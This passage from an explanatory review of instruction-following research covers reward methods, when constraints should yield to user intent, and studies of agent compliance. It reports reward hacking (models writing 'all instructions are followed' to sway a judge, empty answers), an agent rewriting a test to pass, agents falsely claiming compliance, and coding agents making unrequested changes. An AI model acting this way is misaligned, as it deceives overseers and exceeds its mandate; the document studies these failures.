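CALIF slightly raised average quality but lost 57% of the gain in constraint satisfaction. When Yoon and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol compare responses directly, it preferred CALIF's responses to those from checker-only training 78% of the time, counting ties as half a win.

On prompts where a model went from failing to passing, quality fell by only 0.28 points with CALIF, compared with 2.05 with checkers alone. This suggests that most of the larger drop was avoidable. But CALIF passed fewer prompts, and the ones it passed may have had the constraints that were easiest to combine with a good answer.

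The improvement carried over to the three benchmarks with broader criteria. CALIF beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while checker-only training did so in 14. CALIF beat checker-only training in 41 of the 45. The four exceptions concerned format, the category most similar to the training constraints.

Yoon and colleagues removed each bound in turn to test whether CALIF needed both. These results are for Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning off:

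| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.22% | 3.98 |
| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00% | 2.16 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67% | 3.51 |

Without the lower bound, the results were much like those of checker-only training. The lower bound therefore does most to protect quality, but it probably also explains much of what CALIF gives up. It comes from the original model's attempt at the full prompt, and that attempt may have ignored the constraint. If the user wants every third word in French, a response that does this will be far less likely than one in plain English. Its likelihood will fall below the range, and it will earn no more reward than an empty answer that also complies.

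The exact position of the bounds seems to matter less. Yoon and colleagues sampled eight responses for each bound and used the results to make the range narrower or wider. Quality stayed at 4.04 and 4.00, and constraint satisfaction at 28.67% and 30.67%.

They also tried replacing the likelihood test with a judge, giving the same 0.1 bonus to responses the judge scored above its own average. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the Tülu 3 model reached a quality of 5.43 and a constraint satisfaction of 26.89%, compared with 5.23 and 29.78% for CALIF. The judge had an advantage on quality because its prompt during training was the one GPT-5.6 Sol used for the final ratings. CALIF takes less compute because it needs no separate judge. It adds at most one pass per response through the original model, which is normally kept in memory during training.

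CALIF's 29.78% is almost the same as the 30% that Pyatkin and colleagues got from the same Tülu 3 model with a reward model. The two methods may have reached a similar compromise, though their training details and measures of quality differed.

### Requiring a good answer and full compliance

In IFDecorator, a system from Guo and colleagues, the reward is 1 if a judge decides that the response does what the user intended and the response also passes every constraint check. Otherwise it is 0, so passing one test can't make up for failing the other. Only the 40-word explanation of the Moon's phases would get a reward of 1.

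A model learns nothing from this rule when all its responses to a prompt fail, because they all earn the same reward. Guo and colleagues therefore filtered prompts by difficulty, keeping those that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model passed one to four times in eight attempts.

The full system raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's IFEval score from 72.6% to 83.7%. Training without the intent check reached 90.0%, apparently with the same model. The full system therefore kept about 64% of that gain while roughly halving the hack rate on trap instructions.

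The evidence on answer quality is less clear. The model's average on 12 general benchmarks barely changed, but these mostly test knowledge, reading and reasoning. Its score on WildBench, which is closer to everyday use, rose from 18.3 to 30.7. However, the judge was the same 32-billion-parameter model that had supplied the training rewards, so part of the gain may come from learning to write answers that this judge scores highly. The trained model's score on FollowBench's content constraints fell from 57.6% to 48.8%.

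A weaker judge also worked less well. When the 7-billion-parameter model judged its own answers, it still reached 81.9% on IFEval, but its average on the general benchmarks fell by 2.25 points. The stronger judge needed eight GPUs beyond the eight used for training.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a rubric, a list of yes/no criteria that covers both the request and its constraints. In one example, a user asks for five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, with each trail's name in a bold, italic and underlined header. The response meets six of the seven criteria, but its headers are only bold, so it would earn 0 under the paper's all-or-nothing reward.

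This strict rule worked best in tests by He and colleagues, raising the share of AdvancedIF prompts on which Llama 4 Maverick met every criterion from 51.4% to 58.1%. Rewarding the share of criteria met raised it to only 53.6%. They report 55.7% for an equal mix of the two rewards, but the three category scores they list for that mix average 52.8%, so at least one of those figures is wrong.

The benchmark also gives credit only when a response meets every criterion, so it favours a reward that does the same. He and colleagues also avoided prompts that overlapped with other skills, such as factual accuracy, so a higher score doesn't show that the answers stayed accurate.

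Rubric rewards depend on a model that checks whether responses meet the criteria. Without training for this task, Llama 4 Maverick did it poorly, with an F1 score of 0.515 against human labels. The score rose to 0.728 after He and colleagues trained it on experts' verdicts. Early in the project, the model under training learned to influence the checking model's verdicts with lines such as "all instructions are followed". He and colleagues then added two criteria to every rubric, one against self-evaluation and one against responses that end mid-sentence, and report that this solved the problem in their experiments.

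### Averaging the items on a checklist

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) scores responses on a finer scale. A large model reads an instruction along with several responses of varying quality, lists the ways a response could fail, and turns them into a checklist, giving each item a weight from 0 to 100. A judge scores each response on each item from 0 to 100. If a program can test the item, the method averages the program's result, 0 or 100, with the judge's score.

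Suppose the checklist for the Moon prompt gives the explanation a weight of 100 and each constraint a weight of 50. The judge misjudges the length of the 59-word explanation and gives it 40 for the word limit, which averages with the program's 0 to make 20:

| Response | Explains the phases | At most 50 words | No bullet points | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40-word explanation | 90 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
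| 59-word explanation | 95 | 20 | 100 | 77.5 |
| Circular answer | 10 | 100 | 100 | 55 |

This ranking seems sensible, but it depends on weights that a model generated. Averaging also gives the 59-word explanation some credit for a limit it broke.

Combining the two signals can also correct the program's mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for a Spanish translation of a greeting, and the response jumbles several languages. A program and a judge without a checklist both gave the response 100, while the judge using the checklist gave it 0.

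The method uses the weighted averages to choose the preferred response in each pair for DPO. The paper compares this with other ways of labelling pairs for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model:

| Source of the labels | IFEval | FollowBench | AlpacaEval (length-controlled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.5 | 71.4 | 36.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 68.0 | 69.5 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 70.4 | 38.1 |
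| Judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 70.3 | 33.4 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 75.3 | 37.1 |

The checklist was the only source of labels that didn't lower any of these scores. But its gain on IFEval under strict scoring was a single prompt, and the claim in the paper's title doesn't hold for general preferences. Labels from the Skywork reward model raised AlpacaEval scores much more than the checklist did, but they lowered constraint following. In RewardBench 2's test of precise instructions, the same reward model ranked a response that violated the instructions first about 60% of the time.

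Early versions of the method taught models to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers added an item to every checklist that requires the response to address the request directly, without unnecessary information, and in a suitable tone.

The scoring takes a lot of compute because the judge scores each item 25 times. This took 92 hours on eight H100 GPUs. Scoring each item five times cut the time to 40 hours, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

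### Labelling preference pairs with checkers

Developers can also use checkers to choose the preferred response in each DPO pair, without a separate quality signal. The results vary widely. When Pyatkin and colleagues did this with the Tülu 3 model already trained with ordinary DPO, its IFBench score rose from 25.5 to 29.3, but its IFEval score fell from 81.1 to 79.7.

In *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) had much more success by also changing the prompts. For each constraint, a language model writes variants that accept a wider or narrower set of responses, a partly overlapping set, or a completely different set. If the original limit is 50 words, for example, the variants might be "at most 60 words", "between 40 and 80 words" and "at least 70 words". The 59-word explanation of the Moon's phases breaks the original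 limit but satisfies the first two variants. As with the relabelled length data, a model has to use the stated constraint to learn which response is better.

A language model also writes a separate checker for each constraint, and the researchers keep it only if it is right on at least five of six test cases. On 108 responses to IFEval prompts, these checkers passed none of the responses that the official checkers failed, but they wrongly rejected 15. A judge wrongly passed four and wrongly rejected 29. Training on pairs labelled by the checkers led to an IFEval score of 85.4%, compared with 80.8% for pairs labelled by the judge.

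With the best training data, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's IFEval score rose from 71.2% to 90.7%, but the test had only 108 prompts, and the training prompts also came from IFEval. The model's best score on IFBench was 34.9%, up from 26.5%.

The related prompts seem to explain much of this success. In the main experiments, the preferred responses came from DeepSeek V3.1, a much stronger model. But when Li and colleagues used DeepSeek's responses without the related prompts, the IFEval score reached only 75.7%. Guo and colleagues also tried DPO with responses from a larger model, and their IFEval score fell from 72.6% to 71.2%.

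The benchmarks in Li and colleagues' main comparison all measure constraint satisfaction, so they don't show whether answer quality held steady. DPO on stored responses may be less likely than reinforcement learning to produce empty answers, because it can't reinforce new shortcuts that emerge during training. But the labels do nothing to prevent empty answers.

### How the methods compare

The results above don't give a ranking, because the researchers used different models, training data and measures of quality. The methods do differ clearly in how they treat violations and what they cost:

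| Method | Quality signal | Constraint signal | Can quality outweigh a violation? | Main cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded reward (Pyatkin and colleagues) | Reward model | Checkers | Only with several constraints | Running a reward model during training | An empty answer that passes beats a good one that fails |
| Summed reward (Peng and colleagues) | Reward model, sometimes a fact check | Checkers written for each instruction | Yes | Writing and running the checkers | Strictness depends on the reward model's scale |
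| CALIF (Yoon and colleagues) | Likelihood under the original model | Checkers | Not through the bonus, but overly predictable answers earn 0 | One extra pass per response | Gives up over half the checker gain |
| Intent check (Guo and colleagues) | Judge | Checkers and judge | No | Eight extra GPUs for the judge | Some exploitation remains |
| Rubric (He and colleagues) | Trained judge | The same judge | No | Expert labels and training the judge | Self-praise that misleads the judge |
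| Checklist (*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*) | Judge | Judge and programs | Yes | About four days on eight GPUs | Overviews instead of answers |
| Checker-labelled pairs (Li and colleagues) | None | Checkers | No | Generating and checking responses before training | An empty answer can become the preferred one |

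## When should an explicit constraint give way to what the user meant?

An explicit constraint should give way when it is clearly a mistake, when no response could satisfy it, or when satisfying it would defeat the user's purpose. Otherwise the model should follow it, even if a judge would like the answer better without it. When a judge prefers a response that fails a properly working checker, the checker's result is correct if a good compliant answer was possible, but the judge's verdict is the better guide if compliance would have made the answer useless to the person who set the constraint.

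### Reasons to follow the letter

Users often have information that the model lacks. A user who bans commas may be pasting the answer into a comma-separated file, where every comma starts a new column. A model that dropped the ban because it seemed arbitrary would corrupt the file.

A model's output may also go to a program. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) notes that developers often feed a model's output into an application that needs a precise format. A model used this way can't determine whether there is a human user.

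Literal obedience is also predictable. If a model can override a word limit it judges unnecessary, the user has to count the words every time. Appeals to intent also make failures easy to excuse. The 59-word explanation of the Moon's phases could result from a miscount or from a judgment that the user wouldn't mind nine extra words, and a reader can't tell which from the text.

### Reasons to read for intent

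People make mistakes when they write instructions. For example, a user might write, "Invite the team to Ana's surprise party, and make sure Ana hears about it." The user almost certainly left out a "never", and a model that followed the literal words would spoil the surprise. People also contradict themselves, especially in long prompts or when they paste in old instructions. A constraint can also defeat its own purpose, as when someone sets a low length limit to make safety instructions easier to follow, but the limit leaves no room for one of the steps.

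In all these cases, the evidence of what the user meant comes from the prompt or its context. A general preference for detailed answers is much weaker evidence, because a user who sets a 50-word limit has already asked for less detail.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says models need to understand people's intentions so that they can use good judgment where their instructions don't address a situation. In the new text, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI criticises a model that "follows instructions only literally, or optimizes for immediate approval", because it will fail in cases its users didn't foresee. But OpenAI also objects to a model that privately decides what someone "really"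 wants, since this replaces that person's judgment with the model's.

Under the new rules, a model can point out that a user may regret an instruction, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as a decision the user has already made. For the Moon prompt, the model could mention that 50 words leaves little room for the crescent and gibbous phases, but it shouldn't silently write 59 words on the grounds that the user would probably have wanted them.

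The 2025 version has more specific rules for difficult instructions:

- If the model suspects that an instruction is a mistake, the instruction doesn't apply.
- If the model can't carry out an instruction, it should be open about this and follow the rest, or decline if it can't proceed.
- If the user's intent is unclear, the model should give a robust answer or a safe guess, state its assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate.
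- It should avoid trivial questions, but it should usually ask before a potentially costly action if the user may have made a mistake.

Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found them similar in practice, so these rules probably still describe what OpenAI wants. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

OpenAI's models don't always follow these rules. The German news site KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic.

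Anthropic's equivalent document is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses to train Claude. In the introduction, Anthropic says it wants Claude to apply broad principles instead of mechanically following specific rules. It grants that rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, and it keeps a few absolute ones for high-stakes behavior. But it warns that rules can work badly in unforeseen situations or when a model follows them too rigidly. Anthropic is discussing its own rules for Claude, not a user's word limit, but the trade-off is much the same.

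### JSON for a program

Suppose a company's billing software sends a model an invoice and asks for the customer's name and the total, with the entire output in JSON. The model should return this and nothing else:

`{"customer": "Lindqvist", "total": 240}`

When only a program will read the response, a friendly opening line helps no one and could crash the program. The model should then follow the constraint, even if a judge prefers a response with an explanation.

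If the invoice has no total, the model should still keep to the format if it can, for example by entering `null`. This is harder when the format requires a number. Entering 0 would produce valid JSON, but the software would record that the customer owes nothing. A short error message in plain text would break the format and probably stop the program, but that is better than sending out a wrong bill. A checker that tests only for valid JSON would accept the 0 and reject the error message.

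A user may also ask for something the developer has ruled out. If the developer requires JSON and the user types "answer in plain sentences", the developer's constraint takes precedence, because OpenAI gives developers' instructions more authority than users'. When instructions conflict, OpenAI wants the model to follow both the letter and the spirit of the one with more authority. The model could therefore put plain sentences inside a text field, if the developer's format has one.

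### Three words over the limit

If a user asks for a biography of at most 100 words and the model writes 103, it should have cut three words. Almost any biography of that length can lose three words without losing anything the reader would miss, so this violation is usually a counting error rather than a considered reading of what the user wanted.

The model often doesn't know whether the limit is firm. Let $p$ be the chance that it is, $h$ the harm of exceeding a firm limit, and $c$ the quality lost by cutting three words. Going over is worthwhile only if

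$$p \times h < c.$$

Suppose the cut lowers quality by 0.1 points, while a submission form that rejects the biography leaves the user 5 points worse off. The model should then exceed the limit only if there is less than a 2% chance that the limit is firm, and people who write "at most 100 words" mean it literally far more often than that.

The model doesn't need to ask the user about any of this, and a note admitting that the biography exceeds the limit would make the response even longer. If programs might count hyphenated words differently, the model can aim for 95 words.

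A grader judging a finished biography that runs three words over its limit needs to know what it is for, because the extra words barely matter on a website with plenty of space. Test designers who want a single correct verdict should therefore state the user's purpose in the prompt.

### A summary in alphabetical order

Suppose a user asks for a summary in which each word begins with the next letter of the alphabet. This constraint will usually make the summary worse, but the user clearly chose it on purpose. They may want a puzzle, a memory aid or a test of the model, and an ordinary summary would serve none of these purposes.

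The model should therefore follow the constraint and write the best summary it allows. For a passage about the waxing moon, it could write "A bright crescent daily expands, filling gradually," which is stilted but true. The user hasn't said what should come after Z, so keeping the summary to 26 words or fewer also avoids having to guess.

If the passage contains something the reader needs, such as the dose of a medicine, the model should add a plain sentence after the alphabetical summary. The constraint applies only to the summary, so a checker that tests the whole response would wrongly fail it at the first word of the added sentence. If the user has also asked for only the summary, the model has to weigh that explicit instruction against the harm of leaving out the dose, and here it should include the dose.

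Pyatkin and colleagues observe that when asked for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, many models prioritize the recipe, while models trained with constraint checkers tend to prioritize the constraint. Neither approach suits every user. Someone who wants to cook needs the quantities, so the recipe has to repeat words like "grams". A good response to that person would briefly explain the problem and give a usable recipe, perhaps with a playful version that obeys the rule.

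### Two constraints that can't both be met

Suppose a prompt asks for at most 50 words and for three paragraphs of at least 30 words each. Three such paragraphs need at least 90 words, so no response can meet both requirements.

The model should first check who set each constraint and when. If the developer set the 50-word limit and the user asked for the paragraphs, the limit takes priority. If the user set the limit and then asked for the paragraphs in a later message, the request for paragraphs takes priority, because OpenAI's 2025 rules let a later message replace an earlier one from the same source. If both constraints are in the same message, neither takes priority, and the model has to look for other clues. For example, a user who mentions a phone notification probably needs the reply kept to 50 words.

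Without such clues, the model should usually follow one constraint, say that the two conflict, and offer the other version. For a short text, guessing is better than asking first, because asking always requires an extra message from the user and a guess requires one only when it is wrong. Asking becomes worthwhile when a wrong guess would be expensive, for instance if the model is about to send the text to a printer with an order for 5,000 leaflets.

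Training on checkers does little to teach a model this. Pyatkin and colleagues keep a list of conflicting constraints so that their training prompts never combine them. That makes sense, because no response to a contradictory prompt could earn full reward, but it also means the model gets no training in noticing contradictions. Simply adding such prompts wouldn't help much. If the reward is the share of constraints met, a 45-word answer that meets one of two conflicting constraints earns 0.5 whether or not it mentions the conflict. If mentioning the conflict takes the answer past the 50-word limit, it meets neither constraint and earns nothing.

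### Habits that look like judgment

A model that breaks a constraint may be following a habit from training rather than inferring that the user wanted something else. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests this with instructions that go against such habits. One asks for advice on several aspects of a problem without bullet points, lists or paragraph breaks. Others ask for code without comments or for deliberately wrong answers. The benchmark has 1,012 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, and AI judges score the responses. After the researchers tuned the judges' prompts and chose the best judge for each type of instruction, the judges' scores matched expert-verified scores 98% of the time.

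The models, all from 2025, had overall English scores ranging from 30.4 for a small Qwen3 model to 75.7 for OpenAI's o3. Models that did well on IFEval did not always do well here. The non-reasoning version of Qwen3-235B ranked fifth among the models on IFEval but only 13th or 15th here (the paper gives both ranks).

That model's scores are revealing beside those of the reasoning version:

| Type of instruction | Language | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
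|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual formatting | English | 21.7 | 57.9 |
| | Chinese | 38.7 | 69.0 |
| Deliberately wrong answers | English | 21.9 | 58.4 |
| | Chinese | 20.4 | 94.6 |
| Faulty questions | English | 34.8 | 5.9 |
| | Chinese | 45.2 | 17.0 |

A ban on bullet points leaves little room for interpretation, so the low formatting scores are hard to explain as attempts to serve the user's real wishes. The reasoning version of the model also obeyed far more often, the opposite of what we would expect if the model broke the rules because it had thought about what the user meant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model plan for an unusual constraint and catch violations in a draft.

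The results for wrong answers also suggest habit. The reasoning version scored 94.6 in Chinese and 58.4 in English. It might be reasonable to infer that nobody wants false information, but that inference shouldn't depend much on the language of the request.

The pattern reverses on the faulty questions, where the reasoning version did much worse. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this reversal. They designed these questions to break the usual assumption that a question is accurate and has a reasonable answer, so the model has to detect the fault. Reasoning seems to have helped Qwen follow strange instructions without helping it detect a user's mistake, and a model needs both skills to set aside a constraint only when it should. However, the category has only 45 questions in each language, and although the smaller Qwen3 models show the same drop, other model families may not.

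Zhang and colleagues blame the well-formatted example answers used in supervised fine-tuning. This is plausible, but every model they tested had been fine-tuned in some way, so they had no model without fine-tuning for comparison. They also concede that many of their instructions have no practical use. The formatting bans are an exception, since many people dislike bullet points, and a model that adds them anyway violates a clear request when nothing suggests the user meant something else.

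## Does the gap also appear in AI agents and business systems?

The gap also appears when language models carry out tasks over many steps or answer a company's customers. In these settings, researchers usually compare rule violations with whether the model completed the task or answered correctly, and rarely ask users how satisfied they were.

An agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example by opening files, running code or issuing refunds. Its user usually judges the final result, but a constraint may concern how the agent produced it. Suppose a developer writes, "Fix the bug in the date parser. Do not edit the tests." One agent repairs the parser, while another rewrites the failing test so that it accepts the wrong date. Both report that all the tests pass, so a rater who reads only the reports has no reason to prefer the first agent. To check this constraint, a program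 has to compare the test files from before and after the agent's work. If the constraint is instead to read each file individually, the files don't show whether the agent complied, so the program needs a log of the agent's actions.

Companies set many rules for how a task must be done. *PolicyGuard* (2026) gives the examples of verifying a customer's identity before a refund and getting explicit confirmation before a booking. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls it "corrupt success" when an agent completes a task by breaking such rules. Benchmarks that check only the outcome score these runs the same as runs that followed the rules.

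### Promised and actual compliance

Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, tested whether agents follow the procedures they agree to. The six models, all from 2024 and 2025, worked on tasks such as checking 50 files. The tool-call log, an automatic record of each tool the agent used, showed whether it had opened the files one by one or in a batch. The gap is the share of sessions in which the model's text claims compliance minus the share in which the log shows it. Claude Sonnet 4 promised to follow the procedure in all ten sessions with the default prompt and did so in none, a gap of 100 percentage points. Across the six models, agents promised to comply in at least 90% of sessions and complied in 0%.

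These figures depend on the wording of the prompt. Shin gives the default wording as "check these files", and the paper doesn't make clear whether an instruction to open each file individually came with it. If it didn't, a batch read broke no stated constraint. Other versions of the prompt gave very different results:

| Model | Files read individually, default prompt | With "do NOT batch read" | With "deadline tomorrow" |
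|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 93% | 70% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 48% |

Four of the six models mostly obeyed the explicit ban. GPT-4o and Llama mostly ignored it, which is clear evidence of a gap in those two models. The deadline raised the average to 75%, compared with 66% for the ban. This is odd, because a deadline is a reason to read files in batches. The prompts may have differed in more than the phrases Shin quotes.

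Compliance also varied greatly between five types of task:

| Procedure | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Read each file individually | 0% |
| Find and mask personal data before analysing it | 4% |
| Read three sources individually, then compare them | 20% |
| Report on each file before going on to the next | 63% |
| Record a reason for each decision | 97% |

Shin attributes this pattern to preference training, which rewards explanations that raters can read but not steps they can't see. That is plausible, but the experiments didn't vary the reward, and the tasks differ in other ways. A convenient shortcut can't fully explain the pattern, because the models skipped the masking in 96% of sessions even though that task offered no batch tool. The models were also capable of following procedures, since in a separate test with the default prompt, they complied fully in all 30 sessions after a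 single correction from the user.

### What a reader can tell from the text

Shin also had nine people classify sessions as genuine, partial or false compliance from the text alone. A majority of them recognised none of the 15 compliant sessions. Random guessing would have identified about five, so the raters probably leaned towards the other labels. AI judges were right 40–53% of the time on average and 60% at best, compared with about 33% for guessing.

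Shin goes further and offers a proof that no reader, human or AI, could detect the gap from text. Let $B$ be 1 if the agent complied and 0 if it didn't, let $Y$ be the text, and let $p(Y)$ be the chance of compliance given that text. The proof concerns the part of the behaviour that the text doesn't predict,

$$D = B - p(Y),$$

and it assumes that $D$ is statistically independent of $Y$. But $D$ can only be $1 - p(Y)$ or $-p(Y)$. Unless the text reveals compliance perfectly, those values are independent of the text only if $p(Y)$ is the same for every text. The proof therefore assumes that the text carries no information about compliance, which is what it set out to show. A narrower claim does hold. If two agents write identical reports, nobody can tell from the reports which one followed the procedure.

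The nine raters classified sessions but didn't say how satisfied they were. Their answers suggest that people who see only the text may be unable to penalize a process violation, but don't show whether users would mind the violation once they found out about it.

### Coding agents that do more than the task requires

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 1,000 tasks from real software projects. It measured ten kinds of violation or error, along with failure to do the task. Some concern the code itself, such as invalid syntax or changes to parts that should have stayed the same. Others involve creating, altering or deleting files without being asked, or changing the wider computing environment, such as by installing packages.

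These are some of the results for 200 tasks in which the agent had to run or test a function:

| | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OpenHands with GPT-5 | Agno with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to do the task | 0.5% | 31.5% | 98.0% |
| Created unrequested files | 79.0% | 21.0% | 2.5% |
| Changed existing files | 8.5% | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Changed the environment unnecessarily | 28.0% | 16.5% | 0.5% |

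Claude Code almost always did the task, and its failure rate was only 1–2% when it wrote code or managed files. But 79% of its runs included unrequested files, which a benchmark that measured only task success would miss. Agno seldom changed anything it shouldn't have, but it also seldom did the task. An agent that only reads and describes a function has few opportunities to overstep, much as the circular answer about the Moon easily meets a word limit.

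Most of these boundaries were implied. A typical prompt is to test a named function in a named project, with no ban on new files. A leftover test script might annoy one developer, but another might want to keep it. The most common violation, which reached 98.5% in one setting, combines failing to read a necessary file with reading an unnecessary one, so its frequency can't establish Do and colleagues' conclusion that agents tend to act before reading what they need.

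They also tried stating the boundaries. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model, they added general rules to the prompt, such as limiting all changes to what the task requires. Their published averages include task failure, so these figures separate the two:

| Agent | Average rate of the ten violations and errors | Failed to do the task |
|---|---|---|
| smolagents, without rules | 10.8% | 32.1% |
| smolagents, with rules | 9.9% | 44.0% |
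| OpenHands, without rules | 16.0% | 40.1% |
| OpenHands, with rules | 14.1% | 46.9% |

The rules reduced violations slightly, but the agents failed more often. With specialised editing tools and only the rules relevant to each task, both agents had fewer violations and failures than they had originally, so the trade-off in the table wasn't inevitable.

### How well judges read long logs

Programs measured most of the violations, but a Gemini 3 Flash judge decided whether the agent had done the task, read the right files, changed the environment or wasted computing resources. Do and colleagues compared its verdicts on 200 runs with the majority verdict of three people:

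| Check | Agreement | Cohen's $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|
| Read the right files | 96.5% | 0.85 |
| Wasted resources | 93.5% | −0.02 |
| Changed the environment | 92.5% | −0.01 |
| Did the task | 72.0% | 0.37 |

They conclude that judges do well on the simpler checks but struggle to decide whether an agent followed its instructions, which requires tracking every action through a long log. The judge disagreed with people on 28% of runs for the instruction-following check, so Claude Code's 0.5% failure rate is uncertain.

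The agreement figures for resources and the environment are less reassuring than they look. Cohen's $\kappa$ adjusts the observed agreement, $P_o$, for the agreement expected by chance, $P_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Suppose that, out of 200 runs, the judge flags one for changing the environment and the people flag 14 others, or the reverse. They agree on the remaining 185, or 92.5%. Chance agreement is $0.005 \times 0.07 + 0.995 \times 0.93$, or about 92.6%, so $\kappa$ is about −0.01, as in the table. If both published figures cover the same 200 runs, and violations were as rare as Do and colleagues report, a negative $\kappa$ at this level of agreement means that the judge and the people never flagged the same run. Do and colleagues attribute the low $\kappa$ values to the rarity of violations. That is a fair explanation, but this sample still provides no evidence that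 the judge, on which the 28% rate for Claude Code depends, can recognise such a violation.

This study shows that task success doesn't reliably indicate how much else an agent changed. It has no user ratings, so it can't show whether developers were happy with the runs where the agent overstepped.

### Company guidelines in customer service

Companies also use judges to look for violations in conversations with customers. *COMPLIBENCH* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested such judges on 318 artificial conversations about airlines, healthcare and insurance, with an average of 3.7 violations each. The researchers took real companies' guidelines and secretly replaced some with incompatible versions. One model then played the customer and another followed the altered guidelines, so the researchers knew where each violation should occur. They favoured alterations that an AI judge had failed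 to notice, so the results probably understate how well judges detect ordinary violations.

The ranges below cover the three industries. On compliant turns, the judge also had to name the guideline that applied:

| Judge | Violations caught | Compliant turns correct | Entire conversations correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91–95% | 88–92% | 49–57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82–90% | 78–87% | 21–39% |
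| GPT-5 | 78–84% | 92–93% | 28–47% |
| GPT-4o | 51–57% | 83–90% | 11–18% |

Most of GPT-5's errors came from matching a turn to the wrong guideline. In the rest, it tended to be too strict with compliant turns, for instance by demanding exact wording, and too lenient with violations.

Reward models did worse. One passed 95–97% of compliant turns but caught only 35–47% of violations. Another caught about 90–96% of violations but passed only 14–25% of compliant turns. Yang and colleagues treated a positive reward as a pass and a negative one as a failure, but rewards learned from comparisons have no natural zero, so these results don't show how well the models would rank a compliant reply against a violating one.

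Some of the benchmark's labels are debatable. In one conversation, a customer reports a damaged wheelchair, and the guideline requires a transfer "to a human agent or claims workflow". The assistant starts taking the claim details itself. GPT-5 accepted this as a claims workflow, but the benchmark labels it a violation. A real customer might well have been pleased to get help immediately, but the benchmark has no satisfaction ratings, and a model played the customer.

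### Violations and correct answers

In *The Instruction Gap*, Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026) scored rule violations and answer correctness separately. They work at Yellow.ai, which sells customer-service agents, and used 600 queries from its internal benchmark. Each model received a set of business rules, a query and reference material. The rules for an IT support agent, for example, limited answers to four sentences and 100 words and required an empathetic opening and a follow-up question.

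| Model | Violations over 600 answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 660 | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 731 | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 782 | 87% |
| o4-mini | 812 | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1,077 | 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,330 | 76% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini were almost equally accurate, but the smaller model broke nearly 300 more rules. A company that chose between them by accuracy alone would miss that difference. Across all 13 model configurations, though, models that broke fewer rules usually answered more accurately (the correlation between violations and correct answers was −0.72).

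The paper defines a correct answer as one that also follows all the instructions, but the judge's prompt for correctness doesn't mention them. The judge seems to have used the prompt's narrower definition. If none of the GPT-5 answers marked correct had broken a rule, all 660 violations would have been in the other 12% of its answers, at about nine per answer. Many answers marked correct must therefore have broken a rule.

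Claude Sonnet 4 scored the answers and was also one of the models tested. Tripathi and colleagues report that its judgments of violations agreed well with people's, but they give no figures. No customers rated the answers, and correctness is a poor measure of their satisfaction here because the company sets the rules and customers usually never see them. For example, one set of rules forbids the assistant to suggest contacting support, but a frustrated customer might prefer an answer that does so.

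In *GAUGE* (2026), three people independently gave satisfaction ratings to 150 conversations from a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under company policies. The raters largely agreed with one another, but their ratings carried almost no information about whether the agent had completed the task. Judges based on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 predicted the ratings about as well as one person's ratings predicted another's, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.83. A judge can therefore predict satisfaction very well and still reveal little about whether the agent did its job. However, the raters weren't the customers. Real customers might lower their ratings if a promised refund didn't arrive, but they would be much less likely to discover that the agent had skipped an identity check.

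## Are preference scores a sound target for alignment?

Preference scores are good evidence of what people want from a response, but they are a risky target on their own. If a reward model gives slightly too little weight to constraints, a developer who selects or trains hard for the highest score can end up with a model that often breaks them. The size of this effect depends on the method. In at least one large test, reward models favoured compliant responses, though only weakly.

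### How a small error could become a habit

The argument against a single score has three steps:

1. A single score lets other merits make up for a broken constraint, at a rate that nobody chose.
2. Optimizing the score finds the responses for which that exchange pays best.
3. A small error in the rate can therefore become a systematic habit of breaking constraints.

The simplest kind of optimization is best-of-n selection, in which a model writes $n$ drafts and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose a model's drafts for the Moon prompt come in three kinds, and a draft's score is its quality plus a weight $w$ if it meets the constraints. These are invented figures:

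| Draft | Share of drafts | Quality | Complies | Score if $w=1$ | Score if $w=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
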